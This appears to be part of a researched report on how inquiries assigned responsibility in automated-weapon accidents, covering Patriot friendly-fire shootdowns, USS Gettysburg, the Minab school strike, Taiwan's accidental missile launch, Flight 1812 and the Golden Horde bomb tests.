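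The word "autonomous" may have caused some of the confusion. The RAF board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors in the Tornado's loss, but it meant that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. SpaceNews later reported that the Defense Science Board had found that the Patriots had too much autonomy. The Defense Science Board itself called the operating protocol "largely automatic", which doesn't rule out a person launching the missile.

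The Patriot crew fired, but their training had discouraged them from questioning what the screen showed. The RAF board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats and not been trained to spot false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Indian research centre CAPSS (2026) quotes a US Patriot platoon leader who considered the training battles unrealistic, with so much going on at once that "all it trains you to do is just react".

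Sources differ on how long the crew had. The RAF board put it at about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The RAF board's figure seems more reliable for the Tornado because it comes from an accident investigation with access to witness statements and flight data, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

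### The findings side by side

The four bodies took up different questions, which accounts for much of the difference between their answers.

| Inquiry | Question | Main findings | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Ministry of Defence) | What caused the loss of the Tornado? | Eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the jet's faulty IFF | None mentioned in the public summary |
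| US Central Command | What happened in each incident, and did the operators act properly? | Tornado: the crew followed the rules and were not negligent. F/A-18: operators at three sites made the same mistake, and somebody broke launch procedures | Nobody disciplined in either case |
| Defense Science Board | What should the Patriot programme learn from the war? | IFF "performed very poorly", batteries were badly connected, and operators trained to trust the software ran a largely automatic protocol | Outside its task |
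| Army Research Laboratory (Hawley) | How did air-defence units get into this position? | Friendly aircraft were the targets in 18 per cent of engagements, and the causes went back to decisions made years earlier | None sought, as the aim was to find remedies |

The findings are mostly consistent. The crew could follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly jet because the rules relied on a wrong classification. Central Command and the RAF board differed in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF, while five of the RAF board's eight factors concern the Patriot and how the Army used it.

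The 18 per cent figure is based on only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. One fewer mistake would have lowered it to 10 per cent. Measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, the two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 sorties.

How many engagements hit friendly aircraft depends heavily on how many enemy missiles there are. If A is the number of friendly sorties, f is the chance that a sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, and M is the number of enemy missiles engaged, then:

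share of engagements that hit friends = fA / (fA + M)

In Iraq, fA was 2 and M was 9, so the share was 2/11, or about 18 per cent. With 900 enemy missiles and the same error rate, it would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 per cent. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic protocol, but that such a protocol was poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, even though it judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success".

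### Who chose the decisive setting

The Tornado's IFF was broken, and the RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. Unlike that fault, the classification criteria were someone's choice. The public findings describe what the criteria were based on, but they don't name the person or office responsible or establish whether anyone in Kuwait could have narrowed them. The ministry published five of the RAF board's 12 recommendations, and none of the five is to narrow the criteria. The closest is that British liaison officers should follow up on whatever the Americans did after their own report.

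Hawley traced the causes further back than the other investigators did. A series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix this in later software, and the crews' training did not cover it. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users went along with the developers' lack of urgency. Army investigators later judged the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. But Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, because they did what the Army had taught them. In Hawley's view, earlier decisions by concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had created the problem.

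Over 25 years, engineers kept adding automation to the Patriot missile system to deal with more sophisticated threats, and the crew's job changed from operating the system by hand to supervising it. Designers expected the crew to handle whatever the machine could not, but paid little attention to what that would involve or whether people could do it. The Army also assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would catch the system's known classification errors. Crews still had formal authority to decide, but more and more of the decision depended on the computer.

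No published finding held anyone responsible for the criteria. Central Command's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado examined whether the Patriot crew had been negligent or had broken the rules, not whether the rules had been written too broadly. Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but the design itself could still have been at fault.

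McFarland's argument that people make an autonomous weapon's decisions in advance fits the Tornado case quite well, except that the public still cannot tell who those people were. The case gives less support to Matthias and Sparrow, who argued that nobody may have enough control to be responsible. The Patriot followed fixed criteria and tests had exposed its weakness, so there were people who could have acted, but no inquiry set out to identify them.

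In an MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues that investigators often stop once they find an operator to blame, because it is hard to establish what led the operator to act. McCarthy follows the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks that assigning blame gets in the way of learning from accidents.

However, the Army did not learn quickly from this one. It developed new software to correct many of the problems, but when it tested the software with soldiers, mistaken engagements and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley adds that these results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. Leaving out blame did not guarantee improvement, though holding someone to account might not have helped.

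### USS Gettysburg and an order given live

In December 2024, the captain of the US cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake by giving an order during a battle. The ship was defending an aircraft carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Its crew mistook returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles, and the ship fired at two of them. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, and everyone survived.

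The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. It found that the ship's IFF and its data link with other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The data link was down for about three hours that evening. People on the ship wrongly believed that both systems were working and that every friendly jet had landed. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to stop firing.

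TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was protecting. A naval officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy said it had since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the ships' Aegis system.

Investigators found fault with people throughout the chain of command and criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology. But they put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This resembles the pattern Elish described, in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system that also failed. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the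 captain had considerable authority over the ship's readiness, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that several pieces of information should have shown that the jets were friendly. The fleet commander also admitted failing to assess the accumulated risk.

Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and killed two people, while the Navy condemned a captain whose order killed nobody. The main reason seems to be that the investigators applied different standards. Central Command asked whether the crew had followed their procedures, while the Navy asked whether the captain's decision was sound given all the information available. The Patriot crew might also have drawn some criticism under the Navy's standard, although they had less information and less freedom to act on it.

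### Minab and a target chosen on old information

On 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The problem seems to have been how people chose the target before launch, not what the missile did afterwards.

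Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), relaying a CNN report, says commanders bypassed warnings in a database that the intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, so its version needs caution. If the reports are right, people trusted some software too much and disregarded warnings from another system, possibly at different stages of the same strike.

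US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

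Outsiders cannot yet check these accounts against official findings. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Until the findings are released, the Minab strike is weak evidence about what AI did, but it already shows that a preset target can be disastrously wrong if nobody updates the information behind it.

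### The limits of military inquiries as evidence

Military investigators can often get evidence that nobody else can. The RAF board had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses, so its account of the flight path, the missing reply and the launch is fairly strong evidence. Investigators have more trouble explaining why people or machines made a mistake. The Defense Science Board admitted to "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

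Much of what investigators find stays secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the Army reports that Hawley quotes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. When MIT Technology Review asked for more detail in 2005, the Army and Central Command would not comment beyond their official reports, and Raytheon and members of the Defense Science Board declined to be interviewed.

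The Navy was also selective in what it disclosed about the Gettysburg. It redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments, and a senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The captain left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour but notes that the redacted report does not reveal whether the Navy removed the captain for cause. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to poor training opportunities, backup and cohesion. It omits the faulty IFF and data link, so anyone who read only that summary would think the problem was almost entirely human.

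Outside reviewers can face similar obstacles. In the 1990s the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Air Force had handled a friendly-fire inquiry. According to the GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, its investigators received thousands of classified documents, but the Department of Defense prevented them from interviewing key officials, arguing that intrusion by Congress would compromise the independence of military justice. The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examined whether the Army had hindered or influenced inquiries into one of its own friendly-fire incidents, and recommended that the secretary of the Army re-examine the disciplinary actions.

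An armed force that investigates itself also has a reputation to protect. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said the Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles, but a congressional investigation later concluded it had downed no more than four of 47. After the 2003 war, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claimed nine successes out of nine. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

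The Defense Science Board also had some ties to the Army. Its government adviser, Mike Eison, came from the Army office in charge of air and missile defence programmes, and gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting. The board later heard from the Air Force, Central Command and outside analysts, and its Army ties did not stop it from criticising the Patriot's software and operating protocol. Hawley was blunter, and included the Army's own human-factors specialists among those who had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room".

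Accident inquiries also cannot establish how often a setting leads to trouble, because they usually start only after something has gone badly wrong. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. Its public summary does not include how many of those aircraft the computers briefly misclassified as missiles before anyone fired. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 without shooting at it, a near miss that became public only because the crew fired missiles at the other two.

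## Inquiries into missiles that found their own target after launch

The Patriot crews fired at the Tornado and the F/A-18 that their missiles hit, but in two other accidents a missile hit something nobody had chosen as a target. In 2016 a Taiwanese sailor launched an anti-ship missile by mistake, and it killed the captain of a fishing boat. In 2001 an air-defence missile brought down a Russian airliner with 78 people on board, and investigators traced the missile to a Ukrainian exercise. Both missiles carried a seeker, a sensor in the nose that searches for a target, and the seekers seem to have determined what the missiles hit.

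### How a seeker finds a target

A typical radar-guided anti-ship missile works like this:

1. Before launch, the crew enters the place where they expect the enemy ship to be.
2. The missile flies most of the way there on autopilot with its radar off, so that the ship does not detect it early.
3. At a set point, the seeker switches on and sweeps its radar across a patch of sea.
4. A computer compares the echoes with the target profile, which may include how strong an echo is and how close it is to the expected position.
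5. The seeker locks on to one echo, which means that it follows that echo and disregards the others, and the missile steers towards it.

The seeker has to search because ships move. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 0.93 km a minute, so t minutes after somebody last located it, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of:

π × (0.93 × t)² square km

If the missile arrives two minutes after the last sighting, the circle covers about 11 square km. If the sighting was 20 minutes old at launch, the missile arrives 22 minutes after it and the circle covers about 1,300 square km. A planner who works from old information must either use a seeker that searches much more sea, with more bystanders in it, or accept a good chance of missing.

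Air-defence missiles often use semi-active homing instead. A radar on the ground shines a beam at the target, and the missile's seeker follows the reflection. The missile depends on its crew for the whole flight, because the seeker has nothing to follow if they switch off the beam.

A seeker that works from a target profile usually finds the intended ship or aircraft if it is present and is the best match. But if the target has left, or another missile has already destroyed it, the seeker may keep searching and lock on to the next thing that fits. Decoys can have the same effect. Warships fire chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that produce a strong radar echo. A missile that steers into the cloud passes through it and, if its seeker is still working, may lock on to a ship farther on.

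Engineers can make a missile less likely to hit the wrong target by having its seeker reject echoes far from the expected position or stop searching after a few seconds, or by making the missile destroy itself if it loses its target. Each precaution also makes it easier for the intended ship to escape. What a missile does when its target is missing is therefore a design choice, even if the person who made it never thought of it as permission to attack something else.

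### A drill that launched a real missile

The fullest accounts of the Taiwanese accident are the Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an investigation report by the government's watchdog, and the Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, the document in which it impeached nine navy personnel. On the morning of 1 July 2016, the corvette Chin Chiang was at its berth in the Zuoying naval base, waiting for inspectors to come aboard for a yearly readiness test. Its main weapon was the Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile made in Taiwan. The crew had two training simulators, which take the place of a missile in a test and cannot launch, and five safety connectors, the plugs that carry a launch order to a missile. The launch came about through these steps:

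1. The crew fitted the simulators at positions 1 and 2, which left live missiles at positions 3 and 4.
2. The chief petty officer in charge of fire control believed that the inspectors would want all four positions ready, and asked for four connectors. The manual forbade connecting a missile for a test unless the crew definitely meant to fire it, but the weapons officer handed them over.
3. A junior sailor plugged in all four. When the control console's display failed, the chief petty officer had the sailor take them out again, and they ended up in the radar room. The petty officer who would later operate the console found them there and plugged all four back in.
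4. Once the crew had replaced the display, the chief petty officer tested the circuits with the console in combat mode, told the operator to set up two simulated targets, and left the room for five to seven minutes.
5. The operator, now alone, decided to practise the launch procedure and chose a mode in which two missiles reach their target together. The software selected missiles 1 and 3.
6. The simulator at position 1 launched nothing. Missile 3 left the ship at 8.15.

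According to AFP's *'Missile practice' caused deadly Taiwan misfire* (2016), prosecutors found that the operator had pressed "allow launch", "launch missile" and "confirm". The console showed that missile 3 was live, but the operator did not notice. The software played a small but important part, because only one of the six possible pairs of missiles, 1 and 2, would have been harmless, and nobody had set the software to prefer that pair.

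It is uncertain whether anyone chose combat mode that morning. The Control Yuan found that the chief petty officer had set it, and so did the defence ministry, as Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) reports. The court found that the chief petty officer had failed to notice it, according to the Taipei Times. Both findings could be partly right, because the console starts up in the mode it was in when somebody last switched it off or reset it. A crew could therefore start in combat mode because someone had chosen it for an earlier task.

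### What the missile had to go on

The missile flew for about two minutes and hit the fishing boat Hsiang Li Sheng 74 km away, near the Penghu islands. The strike killed the captain and injured the captain's son and two migrant workers.

Sources differ on whether the operator had given the missile a destination. The Central News Agency reports the ministry's finding that the operator entered coordinates for two targets before ordering the launch. The Control Yuan also found that the missile had reached the target area the operator had set. The Taipei Times' *Probe after missile blunder in Strait* (2016) reports that, on the day of the accident, the navy showed reporters a chart with a simulated target in the strait between the base and Penghu. AFP's account of the prosecutors' findings and the Taipei Times' account of the judgment do not mention coordinates. In both, the missile searched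 automatically and found the boat.

The accounts are compatible, since a missile of this kind normally flies to a set point before it starts to search. The evidence that the operator had entered coordinates seems fairly strong. If so, the operator had sent a live missile to a real place to attack a simulated ship, and the seeker could find only the wrong target or none at all.

Why the seeker locked on to a fishing boat is harder to explain. Pan reports in *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* that naval officials thought electronic signals from the boat might have caused the missile's radar guidance to lock on. They also said the warhead had not exploded because it was designed to go off against a metal hull, and this boat was made of wood, fibreglass and other light materials. Such a boat would usually return a much weaker echo than a warship, but it may have been the best match in view.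 The officials did not reveal how strong an echo the seeker needs to lock on.

Nobody had checked that stretch of sea for other vessels, because nobody intended to fire. The boat was trawling for shrimp, and at a trawling speed of about 3 knots it would have moved less than 200 metres during the missile's flight. It was therefore almost certainly close to the point of impact when the operator pressed the buttons, and a search of the area just before launch would probably have found it.

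Nobody could stop the missile after launch, so the crew depended entirely on precautions taken beforehand, and by 8.15 they had bypassed or overlooked all of them. The operator pressed "cancel", but the motor had already ignited. *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (Taipei Times, 2016) summarises a ministry statement explaining that the navy fits a self-destruct device only for formal exercises. A former commander of a ship of the same class blamed poor control of the launch key, and the ministry replied that the missile has no launch key.

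### Who had told the crew to do what

The test was meant to simulate the launch of only one missile, according to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*. When reporters asked how the chief petty officer could have misunderstood this, the navy's chief of staff, Mei Chia-shu, admitted that the instructions were ambiguous.

The Control Yuan traced the ambiguity to the inspectors' scoring sheet. Until 2013, the sheet specified that crews should carry out the test with simulators and in training mode, but the navy then rewrote it and left this out. By 2015, inspectors only had to check whether a transmission test of the system and its accessories, "including" the simulator, worked normally, and the sheet cited a chapter on communications and electronic damage that had nothing to do with missiles. The navy had also been installing the Hsiung Feng III on ships of this class for nearly six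 years without writing a drill manual for it. In its *糾正案文*, the Control Yuan formally censured the defence ministry for this omission.

The chief petty officer testified that the Chin Chiang had connected live missiles for its tests three years running. A second ship had done the same, and members of its crew said the inspectors had never objected. The inspector concerned denied this, but the Control Yuan believed the crews, partly because those on the second ship had nothing to gain by admitting a serious breach of the rules. Even so, the unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because ten of the 12 ships in the class had drawn only two connectors for their tests.

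The Chin Chiang was ineligible for the test because its captain had been in command for less than three months. A staff officer at fleet command had removed it from a list of 41 vessels for this reason, and superiors had approved the remaining 40. But the list sent to the inspectors still included it, apparently through a clerical error. The inspectors were supposed to check each ship's eligibility two weeks ahead, but their director admitted that they always waited until they had boarded on the day of the test, and this time the missile was launched before they arrived.

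In 2017 the Kaohsiung District Court convicted three crew members of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the operator to 18 months in prison, the chief petty officer to two years and the weapons officer to 14 months. The judge explained that the chief petty officer had been more negligent than the operator and had refused to admit any wrongdoing. In June 2018 an appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018).

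The case fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only in part. The longest sentence went to a supervisor who was out of the room, not to the person at the controls. But all three defendants were fairly junior, and nobody prosecuted the people who had rewritten the scoring sheet. The Control Yuan impeached nine people, including more senior figures such as the ship's captain, the rear admiral in command of its fleet, and two successive directors of the test centre.

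None of the courts or investigators excused the crew because the missile had searched for its target automatically. The court found the operator responsible for the captain's death, although the operator had not chosen the boat or meant to launch. There was no responsibility gap of the kind that Matthias and Sparrow described, because people had broken clear safety rules. Roorda's emphasis on the last moment at which people can affect the outcome fits the case better, but the operator passed that moment without knowing it, so the court had to ask who should have prevented this.

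### Flight 1812 and the missing drone

On 4 October 2001, a Siberia Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk exploded over the Black Sea, killing everyone on board. Ukrainian forces were holding an air-defence exercise in Crimea at the time. Eight days later Vladimir Rushailo, the head of the Russian government's commission of inquiry, announced that the cause was "a strike by the warhead of an anti-aircraft missile", as ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* (2001) reports. Yevhen Marchuk, the head of Ukraine's security council and a member of the commission, accepted that the crash could have been an "unintentional hit", according to RFE/RL (2001).

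Accounts differ on how the missile, a long-range S-200, came to head for the airliner. According to StrategyPage (2001), Ukrainian forces fired two missiles at a drone. One destroyed it, and the S-200, "finding no target, searched and found the Tu-154". In the second version, the S-200 missed the drone and then homed in on the airliner. Flight International attributes this version to the Russian accident investigators, and the Aviation Safety Network, an air accident database, also gives it. The versions differ on whether the drone was still in the air for the S-200 to find, but both involve a form of rule-based retargeting, since the seeker moved on to a second object without a new order.

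According to StrategyPage, the manufacturer acknowledged that such retargeting was possible but said it was not supposed to happen. This resembles the difference between an AI agent's permissions and its instructions. Whatever was meant to stop the missile from attacking a second target did not work.

How much control the crew still had depends on the type of seeker. The S-200 is generally known as a semi-active missile, and a semi-active missile could home in on the airliner only if a radar on the ground was illuminating the plane. *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, an article that circulated on a mailing list, attributes the hit to an "active" seeker, one with its own radar, which is probably wrong. It also suggests that the missile may not have responded to commands from the ground.

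That could happen without anyone aiming at the airliner, because a radar beam gets wider with distance. At distance R, a beam with an angle θ has a width of:

2R × tan(θ/2)

A beam one degree wide, for example, would be about 0.9 km across at 50 km and 4.4 km across at 250 km, roughly the airliner's distance from the exercise. A crew pointing such a beam at a nearby drone could also light up an aircraft far behind it. Once the drone was gone, the airliner could have produced the only strong reflection left. If so, the crew could have stopped the missile by switching off the beam, provided they realised in time what it was following. In this respect they had more control after launch than the Taiwanese crew did.

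The airliner was flying at its normal height of about 11,000 metres on an established air route, so the organisers of the exercise could have known that aircraft would pass there. They seem to have relied on distance to keep the traffic safe. This was less reasonable with a missile that could continue past its target drone and pick up a second target 250 km away.

### What Ukraine disputed

Ukrainian officials at first denied that their missile was involved, saying that it had destroyed itself as planned and that neither its direction nor its range matched the place where the airliner exploded. Within ten days of the crash, Ukraine admitted that the exercise had caused it. But when the airline and victims' relatives sued, the defence ministry again argued that a Ukrainian missile could not have caused the crash. It cited the wreckage, radar records and the missile's technical limits, and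 said the missile's Soviet-made IFF would have kept it from hitting a Soviet-made aircraft. The IFF argument is weak by itself, since the Tornado's loss shows how badly IFF can fail.

Ukrainian courts sided with the ministry. In 2007 a Kyiv appeals court rejected the relatives' claim and ruled that the armed forces were not liable. The Kyiv Post reports that another court rejected the airline's $15.32 million claim in 2011, although an interstate aviation commission had concluded that a Ukrainian S-200 hit the aircraft. Ukraine's highest commercial court upheld that decision in 2012.

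The rulings on liability do little to undermine the technical finding, because the defence ministry had a financial reason to dispute it and its position in court contradicted what Ukraine had admitted in 2001. Some details of the accepted account may still be wrong, particularly what happened to the drone.

Ukraine also paid the victims' relatives $15.6 million between 2003 and 2005, or $200,000 for each person who died. Its agreement with Israel specified that Ukraine was not legally responsible. Oleksandr Kuzmuk, who lost his post as defence minister after the crash, called the payments "a humane action, not the admission of guilt". After Taiwan's accident, by contrast, the vice premier promised that the government would take "100 percent of the responsibility", and the fishing boat captain's family received more than NT$30 million, or about $1 million.

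### Inquiries that stopped at the launch

The public findings on both accidents explain how people came to fire the missile in much more detail than how its seeker selected the target it hit.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What became public about the seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's defence ministry and navy | Connectors, orders, supervision and the ship's timetable | A suggestion that the boat's signals might have attracted it |
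| Prosecutors and court in Kaohsiung | Whether three crew members were negligent | It searched automatically and locked on to the boat |
| Control Yuan | Weapons handling, training, scoring sheets and paperwork | No finding on what it accepts as a target |
| Aviation investigators (Flight 1812) | What destroyed the airliner | The missile missed its drone and homed in on the airliner |
| Kyiv courts (Flight 1812) | Whether Ukraine was liable | The ministry's claims about the missile's range and IFF |

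The Control Yuan's investigators were thorough in other respects. They questioned people in 83 sessions, inspected the ship and visited the institute that makes the missile. They may have left out the seeker because their task was to find out how the missile came to be launched. Secrecy was probably another reason. The Control Yuan worried that the accident could have exposed secrets about the missile's performance, and on the first day Mei refused to describe even the standard procedure for a simulated launch.

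An investigator could also defend this focus on its merits, because the crew should never have launched the missile, and the quality of its seeker would not have mattered if they hadn't. The ministry took this approach when it promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches, and the navy banned crews from using the connectors without the simulators.

However, the launch alone does not explain the death. A missile whose seeker rejected small boats would probably have fallen into the sea. The chance that a missile kills a bystander on any given day is roughly:

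chance of a launch × chance that the seeker locks on to a bystander

Taiwan's reforms reduce the chance of a launch, which was already very small in peacetime. In a war, crews launch missiles on purpose, so a launch is nearly certain on the days when they fire, and fishing boats are protected only by the chance that the missile won't pick one of them. The accident showed that this seeker may pick another vessel when there is no warship where the crew expects one. That could easily happen again in a war if an enemy ship moves away before the missile arrives.

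In Taiwan, investigators traced responsibility upstream from the console operator to the supervisor, the captain, the fleet and the inspectors, as McFarland would expect, but not as far as the missile's developers. All of them belonged to the navy, and none of the nine people whom the Control Yuan impeached had designed the missile. Yet whoever decided what the seeker would accept as a target had a large influence on which vessel the missile hit, probably more than the operator had.

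This does not refute McFarland's point about control, but control at the design stage will not lead to responsibility unless investigators ask what the designers chose and why. The RAF board did this when it examined the Patriot's classification criteria and found them too broad, so it can be done, even with another country's weapon.

The most important open question about Flight 1812 is what the manufacturer meant when it said that retargeting was not supposed to happen. The designers may have built in a safeguard that failed, which would point to a fault at the factory. Or they may have relied on crews to follow a procedure, such as switching off the beam once the drone was gone, in which case neglecting it would point to the crew and the officers who trained them.

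## Flight tests of weapons designed to change target

In 2019 the US Air Force announced Golden Horde, a programme to build weapons that are meant to change target after release. The missile that apparently went from a drone to an airliner over the Black Sea was not supposed to do this. Golden Horde bombs would share what they detected and divide the targets among themselves, using rules a person had loaded beforehand. The Air Force flew three tests between December 2020 and May 2021. In the first two, the bombs used rule-based retargeting, and in the third a person also sent them a new target.

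### How the bombs pick a target

The engineers started with the Small Diameter Bomb, which glides to coordinates entered before release. They added a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers, a radio for exchanging data with the other bombs, and a processor with algorithms for working together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021).

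The algorithms use "play calling", a term from American football. A play is a behaviour for the whole group, such as hitting several targets at the same time, and the bombs switch it on or off when certain conditions hold. The bombs can use only plays that people approved for the mission.

The mission planner also loads rules of engagement. The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they attack only targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator selected during planning. A target group could be broad. If it is every radar van in a valley, including any that nobody has spotted yet, the operator has chosen a target profile and an area rather than a preset target, such as one radar van at a known location.

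### Three flights

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their seekers were built to home in on jammers, but the software checked the planner's constraints, ranked the jammer below other targets and selected the two highest-priority targets. Somebody had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance never reached the navigation system and both bombs flew to a failsafe location.

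The team corrected the software, tested it in simulations that included real hardware, and flew four bombs on 19 February 2021. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021), the bombs identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets under the preloaded rules and struck them at coordinated times. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force did not say what the targets were, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to tell apart.

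The last flight took place on 25 May 2021 in New Mexico, where two F-16s released six bombs. This time a ground station joined the radio network and sent the bombs a message in flight directing them to a new high-priority target, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes. Two bombs also hit a single location at the same moment, and the timing algorithm needed no software changes.

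| Test | Who ranked the targets, and when | What a person could change after release | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | A planner wrote the rules before the flight, and the bombs' software applied them in the air | Nothing that the Air Force mentioned | Both bombs hit the failsafe location |
| February 2021 | As in December, but with a target that popped up during the mission | Nothing that the Air Force mentioned | Four bombs hit several targets at coordinated times |
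| May 2021 | The planner's rules applied until the ground station sent a new priority | The target, while the radio link worked | The test met its three objectives |

The message in May was ordered retargeting, and its sender could use anything people had learned since take-off. But the message went to the whole group, so software may still have decided which bomb would respond. A live order also does not guarantee a better choice. The command centre that ordered the launch against the F/A-18 near Karbala had information that was seconds old but wrong.

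In the first two tests, the planner had to rank targets without knowing which of them the bombs would find. Suppose, as an illustration, that a planner ranks ten possible targets and that two bombs attack the two highest-ranked ones they find. If the bombs have a 70 per cent chance of finding each target, independently of the others, the chance that they attack the planner's top two is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

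On about half of such missions, then, at least one bomb attacks a target the planner ranked third or lower. On about 8 per cent, at least one attacks a target ranked fifth or lower, because the bombs have found fewer than two of the first four. The planner chose all ten targets, so the decision is not the machine's alone. But a planner who checks the top two carefully and adds the rest as fallbacks has authorised more attacks on the fallbacks than the order of the list suggests.

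### The failsafe location

In the December test, the software selected two targets, but the command never reached the part that steers the bombs, so they went where someone had directed them before the flight. The failure shows more clearly than a success would have that the software's authority depended on a connection between two components. Similarly, an AI agent can carry out only the decisions that its permissions allow.

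A glide bomb cannot turn back or wait for new instructions, so it needs somewhere to come down if its plan fails. According to the fact sheet, the rules of engagement specify what the bombs should do if they find no acceptable option. In the December test, the bombs did find acceptable targets, so the failsafe location may have been a separate default. Keeping a patch of ground empty is easy on a test range, but in a war the planner would have to pick a place that will still be empty when the bombs arrive. Information about that place can go out of date, as it can for any preset target.

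A failsafe like this one also helps only when a command is missing. If the faulty software had mixed up the ranking instead of blocking the result, the navigation system would have received ordinary-looking coordinates, and the bombs would have flown to them. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado similarly failed by producing a wrong result rather than no result.

### What the flights can establish

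The tests are good evidence that, under known conditions, bombs in flight can share data, rank targets by preloaded rules, divide the targets among themselves and accept a new target from the ground.

They are much weaker evidence of how often it works. Suppose that all ten bombs in the February and May tests did exactly what they should have. The highest failure rate, p, that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure in n trials is given by:

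(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With n = 10, p is about 26 per cent. Counting each bomb as a separate trial favours the weapon, because bombs on the same flight share software and settings, and one bad load can defeat them all, as it did in December. If each flight counts as one trial, n = 2 and p is about 78 per cent. Two successful flights therefore rule out very little, though these figures are not estimates of the true failure rate, which may be very low.

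More flights would narrow the range, but only for scenes like those at the test site, where engineers know what is present because they put it there. In the accidents over the Black Sea and off Taiwan, the missiles hit an airliner and a fishing boat that nobody had included in the plan. A seeker that homes in on GPS jammers could have a similar problem with the small jammer that a truck driver carries to hide from an employer's tracking system. Test teams could usefully add such objects to their tests, but there will be others that nobody has thought of.

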